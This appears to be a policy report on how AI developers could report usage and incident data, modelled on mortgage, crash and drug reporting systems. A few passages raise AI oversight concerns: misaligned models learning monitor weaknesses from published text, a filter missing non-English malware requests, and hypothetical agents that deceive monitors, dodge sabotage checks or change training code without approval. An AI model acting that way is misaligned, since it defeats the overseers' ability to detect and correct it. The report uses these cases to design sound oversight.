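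Each row therefore represents one lender's handling of one application. If Ruiz applies to three lenders for a loan on the same house, they may report one loan, one approval she didn't accept and one refusal. Dividing refusals by rows gives the refusal rate per application, which might be quite different from the rate per person.

Half a century after the act passed, the rules still leave a few choices open. If the bank refuses Ruiz in May and reverses its decision in August, it may treat the two decisions as one transaction or as two. If it reverses the decision the following January instead, it must use a new identifier. So two banks that made the same decisions in May and August could file different numbers of rows.

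Lenders learn the format before the reporting year begins. According to the National Law Review's *Filing Instructions Guide for 2027 HMDA Data Submission is Released* (2026), the guide for 2027 data was available by 20 November 2026, with a section on changes and a test version of the filing website. The data are due on 1 March 2028.

### From automatic checks to loan files

The filing website checks each register as the lender uploads it. It rejects impossible entries, such as a decision dated before the application, until the lender corrects them. It also flags unlikely entries, such as an applicant aged 103, which the lender must correct or confirm. Someone at the lender who knows the data then certifies that the register is accurate and complete. A lender can face penalties for false data.

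None of these automatic checks would catch a plausible mistake, such as the bank typing Ruiz's income as 58 instead of 85. To find such errors, government examiners compare the register with the bank's own loan files. Under guidelines from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a body of US bank regulators, examiners pick rows at random, ask for the matching files and check a first batch (FFIEC, 2017). They check the rest of the sample only if they find at least two errors in the same column.

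| Rows in the register | First batch | Full sample | Errors in one column that require resubmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–50 | 15 | 30 | 3 |
| 51–100 | 20 | 30 | 3 |
| 101–130 | 29 | 47 | 3 |
| 131–190 | 29 | 56 | 3 |
| 191–500 | 30 | 59 | 3 |
| 501–100,000 | 35 | 79 | 4 |
| More than 100,000 | 61 | 159 | 4 |

A lender that reaches the limit must correct that column throughout its register, not just in the sampled rows, and file again. Examiners disregard small differences, including dates off by three days or less and loan amounts off by $1,000 or less.

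The samples are small, so how much do they catch? Take a lender with 5,000 rows that makes random mistakes in one column. The chance that it must resubmit depends on how many rows are wrong:

| Rows with a mistake in the column | Chance of resubmission |
|---|---|
| 1% | Less than 1% |
| 5% | About 42% |
| 10% | About 86% |

The method reliably catches careless lenders but often misses occasional errors, which is probably a sensible use of examiners' time. Checking a large register also takes little more work than checking a small one. Examiners sample 79 rows whether the lender has 600 rows or 90,000, because the precision of an estimate depends mostly on sample size.

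FFIEC lets examiners order a resubmission even when errors are below the limit, if those errors would make analysis unreliable. Its example is a lender that codes withdrawn applications as refusals. Even a few such errors could distort a comparison between groups if they were concentrated among, say, Hispanic applicants.

Examiners who sample the register cannot find applications that the lender left out. They can order the lender to add missing rows, but they first have to use other records, such as the lender's application files, to identify the missing applications. Omission is likely to be at least as serious a problem with AI incidents, since an incident that the developer never recorded would have no row to sample.

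Before 2018, most lenders had to resubmit their data if 10 per cent of sampled rows contained any error, or if 5 per cent had an error in one column, according to Banking Exchange's *Parsing CFPB's HMDA resubmission guidelines*. Inside Mortgage Finance's *FFIEC issues HMDA examiner transaction testing guidelines* reports that the new guidelines dropped the test for whole rows. That test becomes harsher as columns are added. If a row has 100 columns and each is wrong only once in 1,000 rows, almost 10 per cent of rows will contain an error. A regulator that plans to add metrics to an AI return over time would do better to set error limits for each metric from the start.

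### What the data are good for

Regulators use the register to choose which lenders to examine and to look for discrimination during the examinations. The CFPB's 2023 review calls the data crucial to examinations and investigations, and adds that regulators use them to estimate how much a lender should repay customers it has harmed. Lenders also spend less time answering separate requests because the newer columns already contain much of what examiners need.

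The industry uses the data too. HousingWire's *Analysis shows proprietary reverse mortgages grew 118% in 2025* (2026) reports on a market study by the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, that drew on HMDA data. Some of the companies that bear the cost of reporting therefore also benefit from the data. AI developers might accept a similar duty more readily if they received industry totals in return.

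Collecting the data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In its fair lending report for 2025, the CFPB announced that it had stopped using disparate impact analysis, which asks whether a neutral policy harms one group more than others. Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026) adds that the CFPB closed every open examination and investigation that relied on it. Suppose a bank refuses all mortgages below $150,000, and most homes in the city's Black neighbourhoods cost less than that. The register would still show few loans there, but the CFPB would no longer investigate the pattern unless it suspected intentional discrimination.

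This is the sceptic's earlier objection that reporting a number is just a burden if no one acts on it. Mortgage data partly avoid this problem because the file is public, so state officials, journalists and researchers can keep using it when a federal agency loses interest. If only one oversight body could read an AI developer's return, no one else could use it if that body lost interest.

### The gap that exempt lenders leave

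Banks and credit unions that make fewer than 500 mortgages a year can omit almost all of the data fields added in 2018, and the same threshold applies separately to lines of credit. A bank loses this exemption if examiners rate its record of serving its community poorly enough. GAO found that the exemption removed only 3 per cent of the new data for 2018 and 2019. In the vast majority of census tracts, at least 91 per cent of the data it reviewed were still available in 2019.

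It is hard to check which lenders qualify for the exemption, because one of the columns that exempt lenders can skip shows whether a loan is a mortgage or a line of credit. If a bank files 700 loans without that column, the register looks the same whether the bank made 400 mortgages and 300 lines of credit, and so is exempt for both, or 600 mortgages and 100 lines of credit, and so should have reported its mortgages in full.

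GAO asked Congress to make the column compulsory for everyone, but Congress had not done so as of February 2026. The CFPB has started sending other regulators a yearly analysis that helps them work out who qualifies. A frontier AI law could avoid the problem without much burden by requiring exempt companies to report the one or two figures their exemption depends on.

### The cost in hours and dollars

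The CFPB's December notice in the Federal Register (2025) estimates that 136 lenders spend 1,510,960 hours a year on HMDA reporting. That is an average of 11,110 hours each, or the work of five or six full-time employees. In 2022, the CFPB (2022) estimated 1,472,000 hours for the same number of lenders. The 2025 figure probably covers only lenders that report to the CFPB, since five other federal agencies have separate approvals for collecting the same data, so the national total is likely much higher.

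An average is also a poor guide to any one lender's burden. The CFPB's *Paperwork Reduction Act* statement in the 2022 filing guide gives a range of 161 to 9,000 hours per response, depending on the lender's size. Small lenders spend fewer hours in total but far more per application. In its 2023 review, the CFPB estimated that the newer requirements added $42 to the cost of each mortgage application at a typical small, simple lender and 47 cents at a large, automated one. Across the industry, they added about $67 million a year.

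The CFPB estimated that the 2015 rule would impose one-time costs of $177 million to $327 million a year, spread over five years, and ongoing costs of $54 million to $68 million a year. Frontier developers are few and large, and their billing systems already count tokens automatically, so their costs per record should resemble the large lender's. But if a regulator redefined "task" every year, developers would have to pay some of the start-up cost again each time.

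HMDA's reporting duty is old, but there are still attempts to narrow it. In March 2026, President Trump told the CFPB to consider raising the asset threshold for smaller banks and excluding "inquiries" from the register. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026) points out that Congress set the threshold by statute, so the CFPB may lack the power to change it, and that lenders already do not have to report inquiries.

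### Small-business loans and Section 1071

A newer duty has had a much harder time. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act ordered the CFPB in 2010 to collect similar data on loans to small businesses, partly to reveal discrimination against firms that women or members of minorities own. Most of the dates below come from the CFPB's *Small business lending rulemaking*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Congress orders the collection |
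| 2017 | The CFPB formally asks for information about the market |
| 2021 | It proposes a rule and receives about 2,100 comments |
| March 2023 | It issues the final rule, and lenders sue |
| 2024 and 2025 | It postpones the rule twice |
| May 2026 | It issues a narrower final rule |
| January 2028 | Lenders must start to collect data |
| 2029 | Lenders first report the data, according to the Native American Financial Services Association's *CFPB Finalizes Narrowed Small-Business Lending Data Rule* (2026) |

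If the schedule holds, the first data will arrive 19 years after the statute. Congress voted to rescind the 2023 rule, which survived only because President Biden vetoed the measure (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB finalizes revised 1071 rule*, 2026). Lawsuits and postponements still kept it from taking effect, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. The largest lenders were to start complying in July 2026, according to CU Times' *CFPB delays small business lending rule compliance by one year* (2025). In May 2026, the CFPB eliminated some of the data fields that banks preparing early would have set up.

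The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* lists the main cuts. The last row of this comparison comes from *CFPB Section 1071 Final Rule A Massive Step Backward*, by the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which campaigns for fair lending.

| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loans a year before a lender must report | 100 | 1,000 |
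| Highest yearly revenue of a "small" business | $5 million | $1 million |
| Price of the loan | Reported | Dropped |
| Reasons for refusal | Reported | Dropped |
| Farm loans | Covered | Excluded |
| Banks covered | About 1,700 to 1,900 | 167 to 176 |

The CFPB expects the changes to save lenders $166 million to $181 million a year, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), and concedes that they leave less data for enforcing fair lending law. NCRC replies that collecting the data cost little to begin with and that the savings are even smaller, so they are unlikely to affect how much banks lend. Both could be right about the money, but the loss of pricing data is serious. Without it, the register cannot show whether lenders charge women's firms more than men's for approved loans, though it may still show that they refuse women's firms more often.

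The CFPB describes the narrow rule as the start of a gradual expansion like HMDA's. HMDA did grow that way, so the plan is realistic, but nothing obliges a future director to follow it. Narrowing the rule has not ended the opposition. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes a scaled-back small-business lending rule* reports that two bankers' associations are still lobbying Republican lawmakers to repeal it, and three lawsuits against the 2023 version were still open when the new one was issued.

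The CFPB cut only columns that it had added at its own discretion and kept those that Congress had written into the statute. This matters for New York, whose new AI office could probably require usage figures by rule. A rule would be quicker to adopt than a new statute, but the next administration could remove it just as quickly. A statute that named tokens and requests would be harder to undo but might be out of date in three years. As a compromise, the legislature could name the subjects, such as volume, industry and unsupervised work, and let the office choose the units.

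### From a loan to an AI "use"

Much of this system would suit AI reporting with little change. Before each reporting year, an oversight body could publish code lists and guidance on unclear cases, so that all developers use the same method to count, for example, a forbidden question that a user rewords ten times. It could also copy the rule that only one company reports each loan, so that a cloud host and a developer do not both count the same request.

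The row itself is harder to copy, because Regulation C mostly standardises facts that lenders and borrowers had already settled between them. A mortgage application begins with a request and ends in one of a few ways, each with legal consequences. If the bank lends, the contract states the sum, and both sides would want an exact record of it even if HMDA did not exist.

Now suppose Ruiz sends a chatbot 40 messages in an afternoon, the first 25 about her mortgage and the rest about a rash on her arm. This could count as one use, two or 40. No moment corresponds to the bank's decision, and there is no code for the outcome because the developer does not know whether she saw a doctor. A regulator could define a use as a conversation, or as a run of messages on one subject, and every company could follow the definition. But the units would still not be roughly equal, as two refused mortgages are,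 since one conversation might be a joke and the next might determine whether someone takes a medicine.

A register with a row for every use would also be enormous, because ChatGPT's users alone send billions of messages a week. It would be intrusive too, since the government would learn far more about people's lives from it than from a list of their mortgage applications. For ordinary use, it is better for developers to report totals and shares.

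Some events in AI are discrete, though, and a register would suit them well. A developer could file one row for each confirmed incident, with codes for the type of harm, how the developer learned of it and how the developer responded. It could also file a row for each major training run or high-stakes decision in its own research. The row for a training run might include its date, whether a human expert reviewed the plan and whether staff adopted an AI system's recommendation unchanged.

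Examiners could then sample the rows as they do with mortgages, if the underlying records still existed. A bank keeps a loan file anyway because the borrower may owe it money for 30 years. But an AI developer may delete the relevant logs within weeks, and an examiner who arrived the following spring would have nothing to compare with the register. The developer would have to save the records behind each row when it created the row.

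## How can detailed data be reported without exposing customers or trade secrets?

An examiner who compares an AI developer's register with saved records could see a patient's messages, the name of the hospital that paid for them, and a note on why a safety filter missed a dangerous request. The messages could expose the patient, the hospital's account could reveal the developer's business to a competitor, and the note could show an attacker how to get past the filter.

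Protecting against one of these risks may not protect against the others. If patients' names are deleted, a rival can still see that hospitals' use has tripled since June. Reporting only totals across millions of requests hides individual customers but may still expose a weakness in a safeguard. For example, figures showing that a filter catches 90 per cent of malware requests in English but 35 per cent in Welsh would show attackers that requests in Welsh are more likely to get through.

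For internal use, Charnock and colleagues distinguish between training that shapes a model's behaviour and safeguards that detect violations. A description of a monitor could reveal a specific vulnerability, which a description of the training generally will not. They also worry that misaligned models could use such information to evade safeguards. This is plausible because developers train models on text from the web, so a published list of a monitor's weaknesses could reach the models it monitors.

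Companies also fear embarrassment, a weaker reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential reporting can spare a developer bad publicity but cannot stop a regulator from finding its practices inadequate. An oversight body needs to be able to make that finding.

### The full mortgage register and the public one

US mortgage regulators receive every column of a lender's register, and the public receives a modified copy. Dodd-Frank required the CFPB to protect applicants' privacy in the public copy, so the bureau adopted a balancing test, which it applies in *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019). Under this test, publication creates a privacy risk only if some columns would substantially help to identify an applicant and some would reveal harmful or sensitive information that is not already public. The CFPB then weighs the risk against the benefits of publication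 for HMDA's purposes, and changes or withholds a column when the benefits do not justify the risk.

Elena Ruiz's row shows the effect. Suppose she is 38, with a credit score of 742 and debt payments that take 41 per cent of her income:

| Column | Regulator's copy | Public copy |
|---|---|---|
| Loan identifier | Full code | Withheld |
| Application date | 3 March 2026 | Withheld |
| Street address | Full address | Withheld |
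| Credit score | 742 | Withheld |
| Loan amount | $280,000 | $285,000, the midpoint of a $10,000 range |
| Age | 38 | 35 to 44 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 41% | 41%, but a range if below 36% or at least 50% |
| Income, in thousands | 85 | 85 |
| Census tract and lender's name | Shown | Shown |

The CFPB withholds credit scores because they reveal the most about a borrower's creditworthiness, and it groups very high debt ratios because they could attract debt-relief scams. It publishes income, despite its sensitivity, and also the census tract and the lender's name. Those last two make borrowers easier to identify, but nobody could judge how a lender serves a neighbourhood without them. The public registers for 2018 left out 27 fields and altered 6, according to the CFPB's *Using MLAR Data*.

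Lenders used to prepare the public copies of their loan registers themselves. Government agencies have prepared them since the 2017 data, so a lender can no longer publish a sensitive column by mistake, and the CFPB can change how a column is treated for all lenders at once. That matters at this scale, since the 2025 registers cover about 4,768 filers, according to Andreano's *2025 HMDA Modified Loan Application Register Data Published*.

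### How easily could someone identify a borrower?

Federal Reserve researchers found in 2005 that more than 90 per cent of a year's loan records were unique, meaning that the lender had reported only one loan of that amount in that census tract. The records don't name the borrower, but public property records often do, along with the lender and the amount. In a 2017 paper, the economist Anthony Yezer matched the two sources for one tract and identified 72 per cent of the borrowers with loans from the same lender.

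Industry groups told the CFPB that anyone could identify more than 80 per cent of borrowers, and "virtually 100%" once the newer columns became public. The CFPB could not tell which research supported the 80 per cent figure. NCRC objected that one study Yezer cited, by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, had probably used application dates, which the public file omits.

Yezer's own match is harder to dismiss, but he used 2014 data, which gave loan amounts to the nearest thousand dollars. If one lender made loans of $281,000, $284,000 and $288,000 in the same tract, an analyst could then tell them apart by amount, but all three would now appear as $285,000. The newer columns that stay in the file can make matching easier, because each is another possible clue.

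Records can also reveal more when combined. *Precision Without Labels* describes an algorithm that links mortgage applications made by the same person, using HMDA data without personal identifiers. About 92 per cent of its matches are correct. The algorithm doesn't name anyone, but someone who already knows that a neighbour applied to three banks could search for a matching set of applications.

Record-level mortgage data had been public since 1991, and the CFPB knew of no case in which anyone had used it to identify borrowers in order to harm them. This is only moderately reassuring, since a successful fraudster would keep the method secret. It is more reassuring that the data contains no account numbers or Social Security numbers, and that criminals can already get much of the same information from property records.

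An AI authority could copy the balancing test, but it would have to add the developer's interests, because the mortgage test protects applicants, not lenders. When an industry commenter asked the CFPB to hide lenders' names to prevent frivolous lawsuits, the bureau refused. The bureau described its policy as non-binding and planned to start work on a formal rule in 2019, but it left the balancing test out of its 2023 review. An AI authority should set a date for repeating its test, because each new public dataset can make an old file easier to match.

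### What bank supervisors keep secret

Banks give their supervisors much more than mortgage data, including internal risk reports and evidence of weak controls. US regulators treat this material, and their own examination reports and ratings, as confidential supervisory information. A bank generally may not publish its own rating. A court can order disclosure of supervisory information if a litigant's need is strong enough. Federal law also lets a bank give its supervisor privileged legal advice without losing the right to withhold that advice from others.

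The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a company or person. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that a company need not prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Information counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Exemption 8 covers reports that financial supervisors prepare or use about an institution's examination, operation or condition.

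Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act would not protect a frontier developer's return to a federal AI office, because neither the developer nor the office is part of financial supervision. Exemption 4 would probably protect a breakdown of computing power, but officials would have to decide what the exemption covers each time someone requested the data. Congress could give developers more certainty by exempting specific parts of the return from disclosure in the statute that creates it.

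Secrecy makes banks more candid, but it also hides problems from people who might have acted on them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve published that number only after the collapse, too late for depositors to act on it. Exempting all AI returns from public disclosure could similarly keep people from learning that a developer's monitors were failing, even if the authority had known for a year.

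### Confidentiality in the AI laws

California, New York and Illinois exempt whole categories of reports from their public-records laws. The New York provisions are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may see reports on internal use | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff with authorisation | Staff with a specific need to know |
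| Exempt from public-records requests | Incident reports and internal-use reports | The same, and copies sent to other government bodies | The same as California, plus unredacted audits and auditors' working papers |
| What the state may pass to other government bodies | Incident reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports |
| First aggregated report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

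California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before they pass on an incident report, while New York's office "may consider" them. A developer might therefore write more cautiously to New York, especially since the office can also forward the developer's internal-use summaries.

New York's exemption may also contain a drafting error. It covers reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but section 1422 requires developers to send the quarterly summaries. A journalist could argue that the summaries are not exempt, and the office might then have to rely on the state's general protection for trade secrets.

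The exemptions would cause a larger problem if a state began to collect deployment metrics. They list incident reports and internal-use assessments, so they would not clearly cover a report of a developer's token totals by industry. If New York's office used its rule-making power to require such a report, developers would have good reason to ask the legislature to extend the exemption first.

California's aggregated report will cover only incidents, and it must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It goes to the Governor and the Legislature, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* has a space for a link to each year's edition. Anonymity will be hard to preserve if only two incidents occur in a year. A sentence about "an agent that deceived its monitors during chip design" might identify the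 developer to anyone who follows the industry.

Developers make their own redactions in the documents they publish. According to AGORA's text of SB 53, they must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for it permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. In the mortgage system, by contrast, the regulator decides what the public may see. Illinois seems to let a developer redact even the audit report that state officials can request, though another clause refers to unredacted audits in the state's possession. The Illinois General Assembly could settle this by giving officials the full report and the public the redacted one.

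The EU relies more on a general duty. Under the European Commission's *Recital 167*, everyone who applies the AI Act should respect confidentiality and protect trade secrets, intellectual property and security interests. Margoni and King (2026) explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that the act sends sensitive information to narrower audiences under confidentiality. Authorities receive material that the public does not, companies that build on a model receive what they need to integrate it, and the public receives a summary of the training content. Members of the public can still request documents from the Commission, which may withhold them to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

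Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that firms may claim too much secrecy for basic functions of their systems. A developer could call almost any figure a trade secret if no one checked. An authority could prevent much of this by deciding in advance whether to publish each column of data, as the CFPB does. For example, it might keep secret the share of weapons-related content that each filter catches.

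### When a total gives a company away

Authorities often publish totals when they cannot publish individual returns, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes industry-wide totals for some of its metrics. Totals protect companies well when thousands of them report, but they would protect frontier AI developers less well because only a few would file returns.

Suppose three developers report their internal use of computing power. Firm A reports 55 units, Firm B 30 and Firm C 15, and the authority publishes only the total of 100. Firm B can subtract its own 30 and learn that the other two used 70 between them, so Firm A used at most 70. That limit is only 27 per cent above Firm A's actual use.

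Statistical agencies use the p-percent rule to decide whether such an estimate is too close. They add up the figures of every company except the two largest and publish the total only if:

sum of the smaller companies' figures ≥ p ÷ 100 × largest company's figure

Here, the only smaller company is Firm C, with 15 units.

| p | Firm C's figure must be at least | Firm C's actual figure | Decision |
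|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 15 | Publish the total |
| 30 | 16.5 | 15 | Withhold it |

The rule focuses on the second-largest company because it can subtract a larger figure of its own from the total than any other rival, which gives it the closest estimate of the largest company's figure. Firm C could conclude only that Firm A used at most 85. With only two developers, no total would be safe, because each could work out the other's figure exactly.

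Agencies often keep the value of p secret. If Firm B knew that the authority used p = 20, it could infer from publication that Firm C's figure was at least a fifth of Firm A's. Since the two figures add up to 70, Firm B could then work out that Firm A used at most about 58 units, which is close to the true figure of 55.

The rule also assumes that Firm B has only its own figure and the published total. If Firm C had revealed its computing budget to investors, Firm B could calculate Firm A's use exactly. AI developers publish many such details, so an authority would need to set p higher than the example suggests or check what is already public.

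Breaking the total down by industry creates more ways to work out a withheld figure by subtraction. If the authority publishes a total of 100, with 20 for health and 35 for finance, and withholds the figure for the only other industry, anyone can calculate that it is 45. To protect that figure, the authority would have to withhold a second industry's figure as well.

The authority could instead report only that internal computing rose by about a quarter, without the starting level, so Firm B would have nothing to subtract from. It could also publish a wide range or wait a year before publishing. Any of these would still show the public that automation was increasing, but researchers could no longer compare the amount of computing with other figures, such as the number of incidents.

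### Protecting customers within a developer's figures

The simplest way to protect customers is to set a minimum group size. The authority might publish a row only if it covers at least 20 customers, and merge smaller groups into larger ones. If a developer had two hospital customers in Wyoming, their use would appear under a wider region. The rule gives little protection when one customer dominates a group. If one of 20 hospitals accounts for 95 per cent of the use, the row reveals a great deal about that hospital. The rule also hides rare events, which may be the most important ones in the data. Five accounts that sought help with a biological weapon would fall below the minimum, so the rule should apply to the public copy and not to the confidential return.

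Differential privacy adds random noise to a published figure so that no one can tell from it whether a particular person's data are included. A setting called ε controls the strength of the protection:

probability of a result with Ruiz's data ≤ e^ε × probability of that result without her data

In differential privacy, the parameter ε limits how much one customer's data can change the probability of any published result. With ε at 0.5, including a customer's data can raise or lower that probability by a factor of at most about 1.65. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

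If each person can add at most one to a count, a standard method at this setting (ε = 0.5) has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the error within about six. An error of six makes no practical difference to a count of 40,000 users, but a true count of 3 could appear as 9 or even −3. Repeated reporting weakens the guarantee because someone who appears in four quarterly counts has a combined ε of 2, which raises the limit from 1.65 to about 7.4.

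Protecting organisations takes much more noise than protecting people. If one hospital can send a million requests a month, the authority has to hide a possible change of a million, so the error could reach six million, which is more than a true total of five million. Differential privacy also cannot make the total for the three developers both safe to publish and useful, because noise large enough to hide Firm A would make the figure useless.

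The authority should add the noise itself, after checking the return. If developers added it before filing, an examiner who found a mismatch between the return and the logs couldn't easily tell whether the noise or a false figure had caused it.

Automated summaries can describe what people use a model for without showing anyone their conversations. Clio, a tool Anthropic described in December 2024, uses a model to extract the topic and other features of each conversation, then groups similar conversations. It writes a general description of each group, leaves out groups that are too small, and checks the descriptions for private details. An analyst might see "questions about refused mortgages, 0.4 per cent of conversations" without reading any of them.

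A summary can omit the detail that matters to a regulator. If a chatbot told hundreds of people the wrong deadline for an appeal, the summary might mention only "questions about appeals". The model writing the summary may also misinterpret a joke, or remove a name but keep an identifying phrase such as "the only dentist on a small island". The regulator would need access to some original conversations to measure such errors, so officials would still read some private messages, though fewer than without summaries.

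### The danger of one government store

All these methods limit what the public sees, but the authority still holds the full return. Hackers have broken into financial regulators' systems. In 2016, hackers took unpublished corporate announcements from the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, and traders profited from them. In April 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that hackers had accessed staff emails containing sensitive information about banks' financial condition.

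A database of detailed reports from AI developers might be even more attractive to attackers. One table could show that a developer's monitor misses a third of the sabotage attempts staged to test it, another which agents can change training code without approval, and another which power companies depend on those agents. An attacker who obtained all three would know which weakness to exploit, which agents to use and which companies would be affected.

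Other parts of government could misuse the store too. Police could search the text of conversations for suspects or political opponents, but they cannot learn much about a person from a national token total. New York may pass reports on at its discretion, which would be much more dangerous if the reports contained customers' messages.

The best protection is to collect less data, which is another reason to ask for totals rather than conversations. Under Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary and must delete them when they are no longer needed. Dividing a filing among several agencies would also help, but only if each received a different part. California, New York and Illinois will receive very similar filings, so an attacker could target the least secure of the three.

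When examiners need the original records, they could read them at the developer's premises. Illinois allows developers to require this of their auditors and to limit note-taking and copying. An authority could also send the developer a program that computes the answer to a question. Examiners would watch it run and take away only the answer.

A developer that holds the only copy of its records could alter them before the examiners arrive. To detect this, the authority could ask at the end of each quarter for a digital fingerprint of the records, a short code that would no longer match them if anyone changed them. A thief could learn almost nothing from the code, but examiners could not use it to tell whether the records were true in the first place.

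## What have reporting duties for cars, medicine, aviation and online platforms produced?

Systems for reporting car crashes, drug reactions, pilots' mistakes and deleted posts are a better guide than mortgage reporting to what AI incident data will look like. A mortgage lender already knows about every loan it has to report, but companies and people who report accidents may never hear of an event or may prefer to keep quiet about it. AI developers will often be in the same position.

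### Car crashes without mileage

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, began requiring named companies to report crashes that involve automation. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. Under the order, a crash can count if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without that window, the data would omit crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver a second before impact.

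An amendment that took effect in June 2025 relaxed several duties:

| Event | Before | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a crash involving a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 1 day, with an update within 10 | Within 5 days; the vulnerable road user must have been struck |
| Air bag deployment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Within 5 days | Within 5 days, but only for automated driving systems |
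| Any other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly, but minor damage counts only in some cases, such as when the automated car hit something |
| Nothing to report | Monthly confirmation | No report |

NHTSA's 2026 *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why the agency dropped the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about the most serious crashes. An AI authority should likewise set deadlines that match how quickly it can respond, since a report filed while the company is still investigating is more likely to contain mistakes.

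Ending the monthly confirmation that a company had no crashes to report also saved work, but NHTSA can no longer tell from the filings whether a company that files nothing had no crashes or failed to report them. An AI authority could require the same confirmation with almost no extra work, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) names 106 companies, and the agency expects about 9,600 reports a year, including updates. At two hours each, they would take 19,208 hours, just over 1 per cent of the hours the CFPB estimates for mortgage reporting. Under the order, companies that fail to report fully or truthfully risk fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

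NHTSA publishes the crash records every month. It decided in advance that companies may claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation system, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. The other fields resemble what police already record. This is a strong precedent for publishing incident data, although companies can claim confidentiality for the narrative, which may be the only field that explains why a crash happened.

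The crash data have helped NHTSA investigate crashes but are a poor basis for comparing companies. Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which relays a Reuters report from shortly before the 2025 inauguration. But Tesla had more cars with driver assistance on the road, and NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel.

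Mileage would not be enough to correct the comparison, because companies also differ in how many crashes they learn about. Tesla's cars send it data after a crash, while some manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. Suppose two carmakers have these results:

| | Carmaker A | Carmaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 100 million | 50 million |
| Reportable crashes | 100 | 100 |
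| Crashes the company learns of | 95 | 20 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 1 | 2 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.95 | 0.4 |

Carmaker B's system is twice as dangerous per mile, but it looks safer even after an analyst adjusts for mileage. Similarly, an AI developer that monitors its agents closely and reports its task count honestly could look less safe than a more dangerous competitor.

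Mileage data is still useful, especially for robotaxis, whose operators monitor the cars closely. Waymo publishes its mileage, and in 2025 its researchers estimated that its driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had over 56.7 million miles. That estimate was possible only because Waymo chose to release its mileage, and a company with a worse record would have less reason to do so. IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by US insurers, asked NHTSA in 2026 to require standardised mileage reports. NHTSA received 14 comments on extending the order, most of them supportive, and decided to keep it unchanged.

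The order also depends on honest descriptions, which Cruise, a robotaxi company, failed to give after a 2023 crash.

### Reports of harm from drugs and medical devices

US drug regulation grew out of a disaster in 1937, when more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had not tested for safety. The following year, Congress required evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it required reports of adverse reactions after sale, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now runs reporting systems for drugs and devices. Manufacturers must report serious events they learn of, but reporting is voluntary for patients and most doctors.

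A drug or device manufacturer's duty to report starts only when somebody tells it about a problem, and usually nobody does. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries found that reporting systems missed a median of 94 per cent of adverse drug reactions. In 1986, GAO found that hospitals' reports to the FDA covered less than 1 per cent of their device problems. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries from devices, so GAO's figure does not describe the system today.

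The share of cases that people report can also change suddenly. A television programme about a drug could double it from 6 to 12 per cent, and reports about chatbots could jump similarly after a well-publicised lawsuit.

Requiring companies to report produces many reports, but they do not necessarily contain useful detail. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that device manufacturers submit 90 per cent of the reports in the FDA's central database. Moore and colleagues examined reports of serious adverse drug events from 2014 and found that manufacturers' reports were much less likely than those sent directly to the FDA by patients and health workers to include basic facts, such as the patient's age and the date of the event. A company that hears about a reaction second-hand may not know those facts.

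Active surveillance avoids some of these problems because officials search existing health records instead of waiting for reports. In 2007, Congress ordered the FDA to build such a system, called Sentinel. Insurers and hospital groups keep their own records and run the FDA's queries on them. An AI authority would be using much the same method if it sent developers a program to compute an answer from their logs.

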